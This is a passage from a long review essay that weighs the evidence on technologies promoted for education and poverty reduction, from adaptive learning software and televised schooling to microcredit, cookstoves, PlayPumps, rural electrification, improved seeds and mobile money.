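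*Remedying Education* (Banerjee, Cole and colleagues, 2007) found that mathematics scores rose by 0.35 SD in the first year and 0.47 SD in the second. A year after the programme ended, the gain had shrunk to about 0.10 SD. A forecast of the lasting gain based only on the end-of-programme test would therefore have been far too high.

Mindspark, made by the Indian company Educational Initiatives, adapts more closely to each pupil. It tests what the child knows, sets exercises at that level and uses the pattern of mistakes to decide what to teach next. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports a trial in Delhi that used a lottery to allocate free places at after-school centres among 619 pupils, most of them in middle school. The centres ran 90-minute sessions six days a week. Pupils spent half of each session on the software and half in a small group with a teaching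 assistant.

After four and a half months, the pupils who won places were 0.37 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.23 SD ahead in Hindi of those who didn't. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include winners who rarely came. On average, winners attended 58% of sessions. The pupils were probably keener than most because their families had applied for places. The trial also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the teaching assistant.

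The same software was later used in ordinary state schools as part of the timetable. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for Scale*, report gains of 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in language after 18 months, in a sample more than twenty times as large. If gains build up evenly, pupils gained about a seventh as much per month in mathematics as those in the Delhi centres (0.22 ÷ 18 against 0.37 ÷ 4.5). That is a large loss from scaling up, but the result is still good by the standards of school programmes and far better than Peru got from its laptops.

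Trials of Khan Academy's free exercises and videos, from before it added Khanmigo, gave mixed results. *The Relative Effectiveness of Teachers and Learning Software* (Büchel, Jakob and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that gave primary classes in El Salvador extra mathematics lessons. Classes that used Khan Academy with a teacher gained about 0.24 SD, those that used it with only a technical supervisor about 0.21 SD, and those taught by a teacher without the software about 0.15 SD. In Brazil, schools instead replaced one ordinary mathematics lesson a week with Khan Academy in the computer room. *Are Public Schools in Developing Countries Ready to Integrate EdTech into Regular Instruction?* (Ferman, Finamor and Lima, 2019) found that pupils liked mathematics more but on average were no better at it.

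*Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* (Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) reports a US trial that gave teachers weekly coaching on how to fit Khan Academy into their lessons and follow each pupil's progress. Scores rose by 0.12 to 0.22 standard deviations. The gains came mainly from classes that averaged at least 35 minutes of practice a week, though the teachers who managed that may have been better anyway.

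### Why guided practice did better than devices

| Programme | Length | Extra lesson time? | Effect on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| US software, grade 6 (Dynarski and colleagues) | 1 year | No | 0.07 SD, not significant |
| Laptops in Peru (Cueto and colleagues) | Up to 10 years | No | None; a gain above 0.05 SD ruled out |
| Khan Academy in Brazil | Less than 1 year | No | No significant gain |
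| Mindspark in state schools | 18 months | No | 0.22 SD |
| Khan Academy in El Salvador | Less than 1 year | Yes | 0.21 to 0.24 SD |
| Mathematics games in Vadodara | 2 years | Half of it | 0.47 SD |
| Mindspark centres in Delhi | 4.5 months | Yes | 0.37 SD |

A laptop can raise a pupil's mathematics score only if the pupil spends time on it doing mathematics and learns more in that time than they would have from whatever it replaced. The exercises also have to be at a level the pupil can learn from, and somebody has to notice when the pupil gets stuck or stops working.

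A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools in Peru's laptop trial found that teachers with the programme used computers in class only 0.8 hours a week more than teachers without it. The share of teachers who had received training in the laptops rose from 28% to 63%, but their computer skills did not measurably improve. Pupils did use the machines more, especially for entertainment. The laptops came with 39 applications, including puzzles, music software and three programming tools, but it was up to each teacher to connect these with the curriculum.

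The US products did teach a skill, set practice and test the result, but pupils used them for only about a tenth of the time given to the subject, and this replaced lessons from presumably competent teachers. Sixth-graders used them for 17 hours in a year, while the average lottery winner in Delhi used Mindspark for almost 40 hours in less than half a year.

Replacing a lesson with software can harm learning. Linden (2008), in *Complement or Substitute?*, tested a mathematics programme in Gujarat. Pupils who used it in place of ordinary teaching ended up 0.57 standard deviations behind where they would otherwise have been, while using it after school, in addition to lessons, was associated with a gain of 0.28 standard deviations.

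Matching exercises to the pupil matters most in classes where pupils' levels vary widely. The average sixth-grader in the Delhi trial was about two and a half grades behind in mathematics. Most pupils therefore could not follow a teacher who kept to the sixth-grade textbook, and the weakest pupils who lost the lottery made almost no progress. Software that starts such pupils on third-grade subtraction can help them a lot because they learn so little from the regular lesson. It adds less in a class where most pupils can follow the lesson, which may be another reason why the American results were so much smaller.

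Supervision and a fixed time slot ensure that pupils practise. Without them, most pupils hardly use learning software. Laurence Holt points out in *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024) that the impressive gains companies advertise often come from the small minority of pupils who use a product as much as its makers recommend. In one Khan Academy study, about 5% of pupils did so, and even a large gain among them would barely raise the average across all pupils offered the software (the intention-to-treat effect). The supervisor need not be an expert. In El Salvador, pupils learned nearly as much with a technical supervisor as with a teacher.

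Much of this could be the effect of extra time rather than of computers. Ma, Fairlie and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Isolating the "Tech" from EdTech*, a trial with more than 4,000 children in rural China. Some children got extra sessions on a computer and others got similar sessions with pencil and paper. The computer sessions helped overall, but little or no more than the paper ones. Two other trials point the other way. In El Salvador, software did somewhat better than a teacher given the same extra hours, and in the larger Mindspark trial, pupils gained without any extra time. The most likely explanation is that software adds most where the alternative is a weak lesson pitched at the wrong level, and that some of the largest gains in the table would have been possible with paper and a patient adult.

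Based on results from Peru, *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025) recommends adaptive software that follows the curriculum. Schools can run it in a shared computer room without buying a computer for every child.

### Skills the tests may miss

Defenders of school computers often object that reading and mathematics tests measure the wrong thing, because computer skills are useful even if a child's marks don't improve. The Peruvian researchers therefore tested computer skills directly. Pupils in the laptop schools were about 0.4 SD better at using the project's own laptop, which is a large gain. On ordinary computers the gain was 0.17 SD and only marginally significant, and there was no gain in internet skills. This poor transfer isn't surprising, since the laptops could not run Windows programs and most of the schools had no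 internet.

The researchers also tested for broader mental benefits in abstract reasoning, verbal fluency, and processing speed and memory. The combined results showed no significant gain, although verbal fluency alone rose by a marginally significant 0.19 SD. Papert could have replied as he did about Logo, but that reply gives a government no reason to buy the laptops.

The objection has some merit over the longer term, because these trials didn't measure what pupils later earned, and familiarity with any computer might help a rural teenager find work. University enrolment, the latest outcome in the Peruvian records, is a crude measure of such benefits because only 6% of the pupils went on to higher education. But Peru bought the laptops largely to improve learning, at a time when 14% of its second-graders met the national standard in mathematics. If the aim had been computer skills, pupils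 would probably have learned more of them, for less money, on a few shared machines running the software that employers use.

The choice of test can also make software look more effective. Mindspark's gains in Delhi appeared on the researchers' own test, which included easier material from earlier grades. On the schools' mathematics exams, which covered the official syllabus for each grade, the lottery winners did not do clearly better. They had learned mathematics, but many were still too far behind for their gains to show on exams set at their grade level.

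## National television, radio and remote-learning programmes

The software trials covered a few hundred schools at most, but from the 1960s some governments put broadcast lessons into whole school systems. American Samoa, El Salvador and Côte d'Ivoire each started a national television programme and abandoned most or all of it within about fifteen years. Mexico started one in 1968 that still teaches about 1.4 million pupils a year.

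### Three television systems that governments cut back

In 1961, when H. Rex Lee became governor of American Samoa, a US territory in the Pacific, most elementary schools there had a single room and none of the teachers held a mainland teaching certificate. Lee wanted schools that would let a Samoan student "compete on equal terms in mainland colleges", according to Time's *Education*. He chose television as the quickest route, and broadcasts began in October 1964.

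The studio soon produced more than 6,000 lessons a year, according to Hack Education (2015), which draws on a history by the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm and two colleagues. Each studio teacher made 10 to 15 programmes a week, and quality suffered. Classroom teachers were told what to do before, during and after each broadcast, and could not slow down if pupils were lost. Science lessons could not use English words that the English course had not yet taught.

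President Lyndon Johnson visited American Samoa in 1966 and declared that Samoan children were "learning twice as fast as they once did". He could not have known this, because hardly anyone had tested them before television arrived. Schramm and his colleagues later compiled the scores they could find and concluded only that television "did not accomplish the expected miracle". Schramm's earlier assessment, *ITV in American Samoa*, found some improvement in English, but to a level similar to that of other schools teaching in a second language.

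Older pupils disliked the system most. In a 1972 survey, 70.6% of fifth-graders said they learned better with television, compared with 23.5% of twelfth-graders. The following year, officials let teachers decide whether to use the broadcasts. High schools had stopped using them by 1975, and by 1979 the studio was making only one series.

Johnson also offered El Salvador television lessons. They began there in 1969 for grades 7 to 9, as the main part of an eleven-part school reform, and took half of the reform's budget between 1966 and 1970. The US aid agency, USAID, hired a Stanford team under Schramm to evaluate the results. Schramm was not a neutral judge, since his favourable reports on Samoa had helped persuade Johnson to make the offer.

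Tests suggested that pupils learned more under El Salvador's educational reform, which introduced televised lessons, than under the old system. *Instructional television in the educational reform of El Salvador* reports that learning gains became more equal and that the lessons appeared to be good value. But the reform also brought a new curriculum and retrained teachers, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from television.

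The programme's good value depended on teaching more pupils for the same money. The government abolished fees in these grades and enrolment rose by 35%, but many teachers then had to teach each day's lessons to both a morning and an afternoon class for little extra pay. When they went on strike in 1971, the broadcasts continued without them, which suggested to many that the government thought a television could do their job. Running costs per pupil rose by at least 13% instead of falling. The signal reached only 60% of the country, and in some schools half the sets were out of order. The education ministry gradually dropped the lessons in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as the country descended into civil war.

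Côte d'Ivoire had the most ambitious plan, to give every child a primary education within fifteen years. It began television lessons in 1971 with money and advice from the World Bank, France and many other donors. Before the lessons began, one supporter estimated that the programme would add 7 to 8% to the national budget but raise the annual returns on education spending by 40 to 50% (Prosperetti, 2019, *Between Education and Catastrophe*).

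*Long-term evidence informs education technology discussions in Burundi* (2026), a summary from PEP, the network that supported the research, describes a study by Michel Armel Ndayikeza and Carolyn Chisadza. They compared people who had been exposed to the lessons as children between 1975 and 1981 with people who had not. Those exposed were about 10 percentage points less likely to reach lower secondary school, and no more likely to have skilled or public-sector jobs. The main weakness is that the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the summary does not explain how the researchers dealt with this.

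One possible reason for the harm is that the new lessons did not prepare pupils for the old secondary entrance exam. In 1976, the year television reached the last primary grade, 55% of candidates failed it, although failure rates had long been high. One historian estimates that schools also missed between 20% and 40% of the broadcasts. When the national newspaper invited a debate on the programme in 1980, about 300 critics wrote in. The government ended the programme soon afterwards.

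### Mexico's television schools

Mexico's *telesecundarias* are small schools for grades 7 to 9, mostly in rural areas that could not attract specialist teachers. In a typical hour, pupils watch a 15-minute televised lesson, then do 35 minutes of classwork with printed guides. One teacher supervises every subject, replacing the six to eight specialists who would teach the class in an ordinary school.

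About 13,000 of these schools opened between 1980 and 2000. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola (2025), in *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations*, used the timing of the openings as a natural experiment. People who were over 15 when television schools multiplied in their municipality were too old to benefit, while younger neighbours could attend. The researchers measured the gap between the two age groups as adults in the 2010 census and compared it with the same gap in municipalities that had few such schools.

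The size of the gains depends on how one averages the results for different age groups:

| Effect of growing up with many television schools nearby | Preferred method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Finished lower secondary school | +7.9 percentage points | +3.8 percentage points |
| Years of schooling | +0.42 | +0.22 |
| Monthly income (2010 pesos) | +365 (about $30) | +134 |
| Hourly earnings | +8% | +2%, not significant |

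Fabregas and Navarro-Sola prefer the estimates in the first column because the simpler method gives too much weight to people who were near school-leaving age when the schools opened. Their argument is sound, but the earnings gain is less certain than the gain in schooling, which is significant under both methods.

School records indicate that most of the pupils would otherwise have left education after primary school. That matters more than the quality of the broadcasts, because even a mediocre lesson can be much better than none. *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education* (Borghesan and Vasey, 2024) goes further and estimates that the average pupil learns more mathematics and Spanish in a year at a television school than at an ordinary one. To separate the effect of the school from the kind of pupil who chooses it, the study uses how far pupils live from each type of school, which works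 only if distance does not affect scores in some other way.

Income gains also depended on the kinds of jobs available locally. Monthly income rose by 121 pesos in farming areas and by 403 pesos in areas with more service employment, although schooling rose by similar amounts in both.

A natural experiment like this one measures what a programme achieves at full scale, including its failures. In 2001 an estimated 40% of the supervising teachers had no formal training for the role, and some schools had no electricity or television signal. The organisers of a small trial would have fixed such problems, so the measured benefits would have shrunk when a government took over. The Mexican estimates already include the effects of these problems. They also cover earnings decades later, and few trials follow pupils for that long.

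The Mexican results give less certainty about causes than a randomised trial would, because the television schools were not assigned at random. A municipality might have got a television school and a new road in the same year. Such coincidences are unlikely to explain the results, since they would have had to occur at the right time in many of more than a thousand municipalities and to help only people young enough for school. Migration is a more serious weakness, because the census recorded where adults lived, not where they had grown up. If educated people tended to move to places with many television schools, the effect would look larger than it was. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola ran several checks and concluded that migration probably does not explain their results.

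### Radio, Sesame Street and satellite lessons

Broadcasting also helped much younger children. In the mid-1970s a Stanford institute and Nicaragua's education ministry developed interactive radio lessons in mathematics with USAID funding. The presenter asked a question and paused while the class answered aloud or in writing. The teacher continued the lesson after the broadcast. Suppes, who had predicted a computer tutor as good as Aristotle, helped describe the programme for other researchers.

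In 1976 the national radio station broadcast the first-grade lessons, and about 50 classrooms used them. *Formal evaluation of the 1976 first grade instructional program* compared 30 of those classrooms with traditional ones and found significantly higher achievement in the radio classrooms. A randomised trial that Dean Jamison and three colleagues published in 1981 put the gain from radio at more than 1 SD, about three times the gain from giving pupils textbooks and far more than any software achieved in the trials described earlier. But the project's own specialists wrote the lessons and supervised only a few dozen classrooms, so a ministry running the same lessons nationwide should expect smaller gains. *Application of Radio to Teaching Elementary Mathematics in a Developing Country* (Galda, Gonzalez and colleagues, 1979) reports that the developers had extended the course to fourth grade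 by 1979. Aid agencies later took the method to other countries.

Sesame Street, the American television series for preschool children, reached a national audience without classrooms. When it began in 1969, some cities received it on VHF channels, which gave a clear picture, and others on UHF, which many sets picked up badly or not at all. In *Early Childhood Education by Television*, Kearney and Levine used this accidental difference to compare children who were of preschool age in places with good and bad reception. Moving from weak to strong reception cut the likelihood of falling behind the normal grade for one's age by about 14%, according to Brookings' *Sesame Street was the original MOOC*. If 20 in 100 children would have fallen behind with weak reception, about 17 would have with strong reception. The effect was larger for boys and in poor areas.

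The census does not show which children watched, so Kearney and Levine measured the effect of being able to watch. Their estimates for later education and earnings are too imprecise to show whether the benefit lasted. The Heckman Equation's *Lessons from Sesame Street* warns against treating the programme as a substitute for preschool, and Kearney and Levine did not test whether it could be one. Still, each extra viewer cost almost nothing, so even a small benefit was worth the money. Mares and Pan (2013) pooled studies of the series and its foreign versions and found significant gains in both richer and poorer countries.

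China's programme was the largest. In the 2000s the government connected rural schools by satellite to lessons from some of the country's best teachers, reaching more than 100 million pupils. *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development* (Bianchi, Lu and Song, 2022) compared age groups still in school when the equipment reached their county with those that had already left. Up to ten years later, the exposed groups had done better in education and at work, and used computers more. In another version of the paper, Bianchi, Lu and Song (2022) also report worse mental health, which a study of test scores would have missed.

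The study's main weakness is that schools got computers and satellite receivers along with the lessons, so it cannot show which of them helped. In Peru, laptops alone had no measurable effect, which is some reason to credit the lessons.

### Remote learning during COVID-19

Fabregas and Navarro-Sola note that when schools closed in 2020, more than 60 low- and middle-income countries turned to televised lessons because too few families had internet access. Richer countries relied mainly on online lessons. Neither group had time to prepare, and parents had to supervise their children, often while working or looking for work.

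The Netherlands had nearly ideal conditions for remote learning, with fast internet in almost every home and a first school closure of only eight weeks. In a 2021 paper, Per Engzell and two colleagues compared Dutch primary pupils' progress over those months with that in the same months of earlier years. They found a loss of 0.08 SD, about a fifth of a school year, so the average pupil learned little or nothing at home. Losses were up to 60% larger among children of less educated parents. In 2023, Bastian Betthäuser and two colleagues pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found an average loss of 0.14 SD, or about 35% of a school year. They found no usable studies from the poorest countries, where losses were probably worse.

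These figures compare remote learning with open schools, and they show that remote lessons were a poor replacement, even in a rich country. The pandemic also brought illness and lost income, which may have contributed to the learning losses. The lessons may still have helped, because pupils might have lost more without them.

UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, concluded in its 2023 *Global Education Monitoring Report* that remote learning had failed to reach at least half a billion pupils, 31% of pupils worldwide and 72% of the poorest. It also credited online learning with preventing a complete breakdown of education. Another UNESCO publication that year, *An Ed-Tech Tragedy?*, was harsher, arguing that reliance on technology had widened inequality. Broadcasts that reached homes could still have few viewers. In September 2020, one educational series on Peruvian state television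 drew ratings of about 0.15% in six large cities.

### Why some programmes worked

The programmes differ most clearly in what pupils would have had without them. Most pupils at Mexico's television schools would otherwise have had no school, and Sesame Street mostly replaced other television or play. But remote lessons during the pandemic replaced a full school day taught by a teacher. American Samoa, El Salvador and Côte d'Ivoire fall in between, because television replaced lessons that teachers were already giving, but many of those teachers were poorly trained.

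A lack of supervision explains the pandemic losses better than it explains the earlier failures. Borghesan and Vasey contrast remote learning in the pandemic with Mexico's programme, in which pupils watch in a classroom with an adult who sets and checks the work. Pupils in Samoa and El Salvador also had such an adult, but those teachers had lost control of their lessons, and many came to resent the broadcasts. Mexico hired its supervising teachers for schools that had used television from the start. Sesame Street worked without a supervisor, perhaps because small children wanted to watch it.

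The Samoan system was especially hard to justify on cost, because a lesson costs the same to make for a hundred pupils as for a million, and American Samoa had only about 6,500 school-age children. Congress paid roughly $1.6 million for the television equipment alone, or about $240 per child, when the territory had been spending $50 a year on each pupil. In El Salvador and Côte d'Ivoire, foreign donors covered much of the starting cost, but the governments still had to pay for teachers and repairs every year.

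Mexico spread its studio costs over far more pupils, and its administrative cost per pupil is about half that of an ordinary school. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola estimate that the benefits were at least 3.4 times the costs, assuming the income gains last a whole career. About 80% of the direct cost per pupil is recurring, and most of that pays for teachers.

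## Technologies promised to reduce poverty

Mexico built its television schools to teach, and the higher incomes that followed were a by-product. Governments, charities and companies have promoted other technologies as direct ways to reduce poverty. These range from a water pump that many African villages soon replaced with the old kind to crop varieties that raised incomes across much of the developing world.

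### Small loans

Microcredit is a way of lending, not a machine, but its promoters also promised that it would reduce poverty. The economist Muhammad Yunus founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh to make small loans, without collateral, to poor people who wanted to start or expand a business. In his 2006 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, he looked forward to a world where people would find poverty only in museums.

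In January 2015 an economics journal published six randomised trials of microcredit, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. Five trials randomly selected which communities would get a lender, while the Bosnian trial randomly selected which borderline applicants would get a loan. The researchers followed households for 14 to 40 months. Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, who introduced the six papers, called the effects modestly positive but not transformative.

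*Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) pooled the household data from these trials and an earlier one in the Philippines. It found that access to microcredit raised business profits by about $7 every two weeks, compared with average profits of about $95 among households without the new access. (All dollar amounts are adjusted for local prices.) The 95% range for the effect runs from a $3 decrease to an increase of almost $25. Meager puts the chance that the average effect is negative at about 15%, and the chance that it exceeds $13 at no more than about 15%.

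Pooling the trials' results is risky if a loan in Mexico at 100% annual interest has a quite different effect from a loan in Ethiopia at 12%. Meager's model therefore assumes that each country has its own true effect, which each trial measures with some random error. It then estimates how much of the variation between the trials' results comes from that error. On average across six outcomes, the share was roughly 60%. The true effects therefore differed less than the trials' results did, and a government in an eighth country could learn something from them.

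The $7 is an intention-to-treat effect, so the average includes households that never borrowed. In the Moroccan trial, only 13% of households in the villages with a lender took a loan. If one household in five borrowed and nobody else gained or lost, a $7 average would mean $35 for each borrower, which is a large gain. But Meager warns that loans can also affect the borrowers' neighbours, which makes this calculation unreliable. The Bosnian and Philippine trials offered loans to individual applicants, so non-borrowers dilute the average less, and neither trial found a transformative effect.

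Households that already ran a business gained more from microcredit, though how much they gained is very uncertain. For households without one, Meager's estimate of the effect on profits was precise and close to zero. This counts against Yunus's claim that even beggars could turn to business.

Bateman and Duvendack (2019), in *Misunderstanding the average impact of microcredit*, accuse Meager of trying to excuse microcredit for having done much less for the poor than its promoters expected. Both sides agree that it did much less, but they disagree about whether it does harm. Meager has the better evidence on that question, at least for the average household, though a minority of families could still end up with debts they can't repay.

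### Stoves and water pumps

About a third of the world's people cook with wood, dung, crop waste or coal, and the smoke kills millions of them each year. In September 2010 Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, announced an alliance that aimed to get clean and efficient stoves and fuels into 100 million homes by 2020.

In *Up in Smoke*, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016) tested a common type of improved stove in the Indian state of Orissa. The stove cost about $12.50, enclosed the flame and had a chimney. It had reduced smoke and fuel use in the laboratory. A public lottery among 2,600 households decided who would get the stove first. A respected local charity ran the programme, trained the users and offered repairs.

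In the first year, the main cooks in the winning households had 7.5% less carbon monoxide in their breath. After that the difference disappeared. The researchers followed families for four years and found no improvement in lung function, coughs, blood pressure, birth weight or infant deaths. The stoves did not save fuel or cooking time either, and families spent more time on repairs.

People had kept their old stoves and went on using them. Early on, the winners cooked only 3.5 more meals a week on a working improved stove than the other households did, a difference equal to about a quarter of their meals. By the third year the difference had fallen to 1.8 meals, partly because many families didn't clean the chimney. Hanna and colleagues point out that if they had ended the study after one year, they would have projected that the early benefit would last for several more.

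Neglected chimneys are only part of the explanation, because promoters had also overestimated how much health would improve when smoke fell. A more expensive stove with better upkeep might have done more, but an earlier trial in Guatemala had mixed health results even though its stoves cost $100 to $150 and fieldworkers inspected them every week. The HAPIN trial later gave free gas stoves and a steady supply of free gas to about 1,600 pregnant women in four countries and compared them with a similar number of other women. Those given gas stoves used them for nearly all their cooking and breathed in far less smoke, but their babies were no heavier at birth and no less likely to get severe pneumonia.

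The PlayPump was a children's roundabout that pumped water from a borehole into a raised tank. Advertisements on the tank were supposed to pay for repairs. The White House's *U.S. Launches Public-Private Partnership for Clean Water in Africa* (2006) announced a $60 million alliance to bring clean water to up to 10 million people in ten countries by 2010. The inventor, Trevor Field, said the roundabout was "going to change the world", according to The World's *The Promise and Perils of Playpump* (2013).

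The promoters of the PlayPump, a water pump driven by children spinning a merry-go-round, should have seen from simple arithmetic that their plan would not work. They intended to install 4,000 pumps for 10 million people, or 2,500 people per pump. At 15 litres per person per day, a common minimum in emergencies, each pump would have had to supply 37,500 litres a day. The makers said the pump could deliver up to 1,400 litres an hour, so even at that rate children would have had to spin it for almost 27 hours a day.

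UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) describes visits to pumps in South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia a year after the announcement, though nobody ran a controlled trial. The PlayPump broke down less often than ordinary handpumps, and its water was less likely to become contaminated. But its price had risen from $6,500 to about $14,000 in two years, enough to equip several boreholes with handpumps. Women had to push the roundabout when no children were around, and every woman the evaluators interviewed in Zambia disliked it. At one site adults paid children to play. Three-quarters of the Zambian pumps carried no advertisements, a quarter needed repair, and at 63% of the sites users preferred the handpump the PlayPump had replaced.

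By October 2009, the US government's $10 million pledge had put 117 of a planned 650 PlayPumps into operation, an official said in FRONTLINE/World's *Interview with Carl Mitchell of USAID*. Other funders had installed about 1,200. The official said that all 117 were working, as far as he knew, and that the programme was generally successful. His interviewer replied that only 13 of 42 pumps still worked in one privately funded project in Mozambique. The following month, Environmental Protection's *Case Foundation Invests in Water for Africa* (2009) reported that the organisation behind the pumps was giving its stock to another charity, which would offer communities a choice of equipment. Columbia University's *The PlayPump What Went Wrong* (2010) relays reports that many villages had gone back to handpumps.

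### Electricity for village homes

Electricity has a far stronger claim to reduce poverty than the PlayPump, because no country has become rich without it. In 2015 Kenya's government began a programme to connect every household by 2020, and cut the price of a connection from about $400 to about $170. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that offered connections at different prices to randomly chosen groups of rural households. Nearly all the households offered a free connection accepted it, but fewer than a quarter of those asked to pay $171 did so.

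Connected households used very little electricity. Lee and colleagues found no meaningful effect on their economic situation or other outcomes up to about 32 months later. An earlier version of the study, *Experimental Evidence on the Demand for and Costs of Rural Electrification*, found that at every price the connections were worth less to households than they cost to build. That comparison may undervalue electricity, because people who cannot borrow, or who expect blackouts and months of bureaucratic delay, will offer to pay less than a reliable supply would be worth to them.

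India's national programme was much larger, reaching more than 400,000 villages. Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light*, compared villages just above and just below the programme's initial minimum of 300 people, which were similar except that only those above it were eligible. After three to five years, the programme had brought more electricity but little economic change. Villages of more than 2,000 people benefited significantly, while those of 300 or fewer did not benefit (Maryland Today, *Study Getting on Electric Grid Might Not End Poverty*). Larger villages presumably have more shops and workshops that can use the power.

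Both studies measured the last stage of electrification, wires to poor rural homes, over a few years, so they do not show that poor countries can do without electricity. Molly Lipscomb and two colleagues compared Brazilian counties where geography favoured hydroelectric dams with counties where it did not. They found large gains in incomes, schooling and property values from 1960 to 2000, a period long enough for factories to open and workers to move. *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, a research review by Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020), concludes that connecting homes is not enough by itself, and that future programmes may do better if they also provide things that let people do more with the power.

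### Telecentres and blockchains

In the early 2000s, the favoured way to bring the internet to villages was the telecentre, a room or kiosk with a few shared computers. An Indian alliance led by the crop scientist M. S. Swaminathan set a target of bringing one to each of the country's roughly 600,000 villages by August 2007, and missed it by a very wide margin. Michael Best and Rajendra Kumar studied kiosks in the southern state of Tamil Nadu and found that many had closed within a few years because they earned too little and lost the support of officials.

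Hardly anyone tested telecentres with a control group, so nobody knows how much they raised incomes, if at all. In surveys, users mostly reported benefits for communication and learning. Researchers at Microsoft's Indian laboratory observed one sugar-cane cooperative and found that people used its computers almost entirely for simple record-keeping. When the researchers replaced the computers with mobile phones and text messages in several villages, the system worked just as well and cost less. Telecentres met a need until people could afford phones.

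Aid organizations began trying blockchains a decade later. A blockchain is a shared record kept by several parties so that none of them can secretly change it. Promoters expected it to cut the cost of sending money to refugees, prevent fraud in land registries and make aid traceable. A 2018 review of 43 such projects, cited in an essay by Fairless on technology fashions in aid, found no documentation or evidence that blockchain had achieved the claimed results.

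The best-known project let Syrian refugees in Jordan buy food against a balance that the World Food Programme, a United Nations agency, kept on a blockchain. The agency reported large savings in bank fees, but Fairless notes that some critics called the project a "glorified spreadsheet". The savings may be real, but they are not evidence for blockchains, because the agency was at first the only organisation keeping the record and an ordinary database could have cut out the banks equally well.

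Projects like these often never get past the pilot stage. In 2012 Uganda's government stopped approving new mobile-health trials because charities were running many overlapping ones that couldn't exchange data.

### Better seeds

High-yield varieties of wheat and rice are probably the most successful technology deliberately aimed at poverty. Plant breeders led by Norman Borlaug began work on wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and a research institute in the Philippines released its first famous rice variety in 1966. The new plants were short and sturdy enough to carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. Borlaug made a modest promise. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he said that the new crops, if fully adopted, could provide enough food for three decades, a breathing space in which to slow population growth.

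Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender estimated the economic effect of the new crop varieties in *Two Blades of Grass* (2021). They could not run a trial on whole countries, so they compared countries whose crops were improved at different times. Soil and climate largely determine which crops a country grows, so a rice-growing country could benefit in the late 1960s, while one that depended on cassava had to wait. They found that the new varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the process had started ten years later, they estimate, income per person in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010.

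The yield estimate is more reliable than the income estimate. Linking larger rice harvests to higher national income requires tracing workers as they move from farming into other jobs, and countries that adopted the seeds quickly may also have done other things that raised income. The income estimate also leaves out some harms, such as depleted groundwater in northern India. Even if the true effect on income were only a third of the estimate, it would still be far larger than anything microcredit or cookstoves have achieved.

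### Phones, cables and mobile money

Mobile phones came to the fishing coast of Kerala, in southern India, one stretch at a time between 1997 and 2001. Robert Jensen had been recording sardine prices and catches there every week. Before phones, a boat that landed at a crowded beach might have to throw fish away while buyers a few miles off went home with nothing. Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007) reports that once fishermen could phone ahead while at sea, the waste, which had been about 5 to 8% of the catch, disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% and consumer prices fell by about 4%. These changes came within months each time a new area got a signal.

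The staggered timing makes the result convincing, because prices settled down in each area only when the phones arrived there. How widely it applies is less clear. Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell later interviewed fishermen in Kerala and found that many were tied to particular agents or beaches, so they were not free to sell wherever the price was best. Sardines also rot in hours, which makes price information unusually valuable. In a randomised trial, Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten gave farmers in a hundred Indian villages free price information by text message, but the farmers did not get significantly better prices.

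The evidence for fast internet in Africa is weaker. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen (2019) compared people living close to the main land cables with people farther away, before and after undersea cables reached the continent's coasts around 2010. Employment rose by roughly 3 to 13% in the connected places, depending on the survey, and less-educated workers gained too.

David Roodman reanalysed the data in 2024 and found that most of Hjort and Poulsen's results did not hold up. They had counted a place as connected only if it lay within a few hundred metres of a cable, but most of the surveys did not record locations that precisely. When Roodman changed how he located the survey sites, or counted places farther from a cable as connected, the effects largely disappeared. Fast internet may still have created jobs, but this study alone is now weak evidence that it did.

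Mobile money lets people send and store cash using a basic phone and local shopkeepers who act as agents. Kenya's service, M-Pesa, started with £1 million each from the British government and the telephone company Vodafone. Its designers meant it to help borrowers repay microcredit loans, but people in the pilot used it to send money to one another. M-Pesa reached 80% of Kenyan households within four years of its national launch in 2007.

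In 2014 William Jack and Tavneet Suri found that when illness or a lost job hit a household that didn't use Kenya's mobile money service, M-Pesa, the household's spending fell by about 7%. Users' spending hardly changed, because relatives could send them money at once. In a 2016 paper in Science, they compared areas where many M-Pesa agents had opened with areas where few had. They estimated that by 2014 M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty, and that households headed by women gained most.

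Bateman, Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere disputed this estimate in 2019. They argued that Suri and Jack had counted people who started small businesses but not the existing traders who lost customers to them. They also argued that Suri and Jack had ignored the debts Kenyans ran up through phone loans and the profits that went to foreign shareholders. The first objection is serious, because trade that has merely moved can look like a gain when neighbourhoods are compared. The objection about profits concerns fairness and would not change how many households crossed the poverty line. Agents may also have opened where business was already picking up. Suri and Jack checked for this but could not rule it out, because agents' locations were not assigned at random.

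A randomised trial in Bangladesh makes it more believable that mobile money has some benefit. Jean Lee, Jonathan Morduch and three colleagues taught some poor rural families, and their relatives working in the capital, how to use mobile money. The migrants sent more home, the families spent about 7.5% more, and fewer of them were extremely poor. But the migrants worked longer hours and reported worse health. Mobile money probably reduces poverty somewhat, but the figure of 194,000 is best treated as a rough guess.

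### Missing complements

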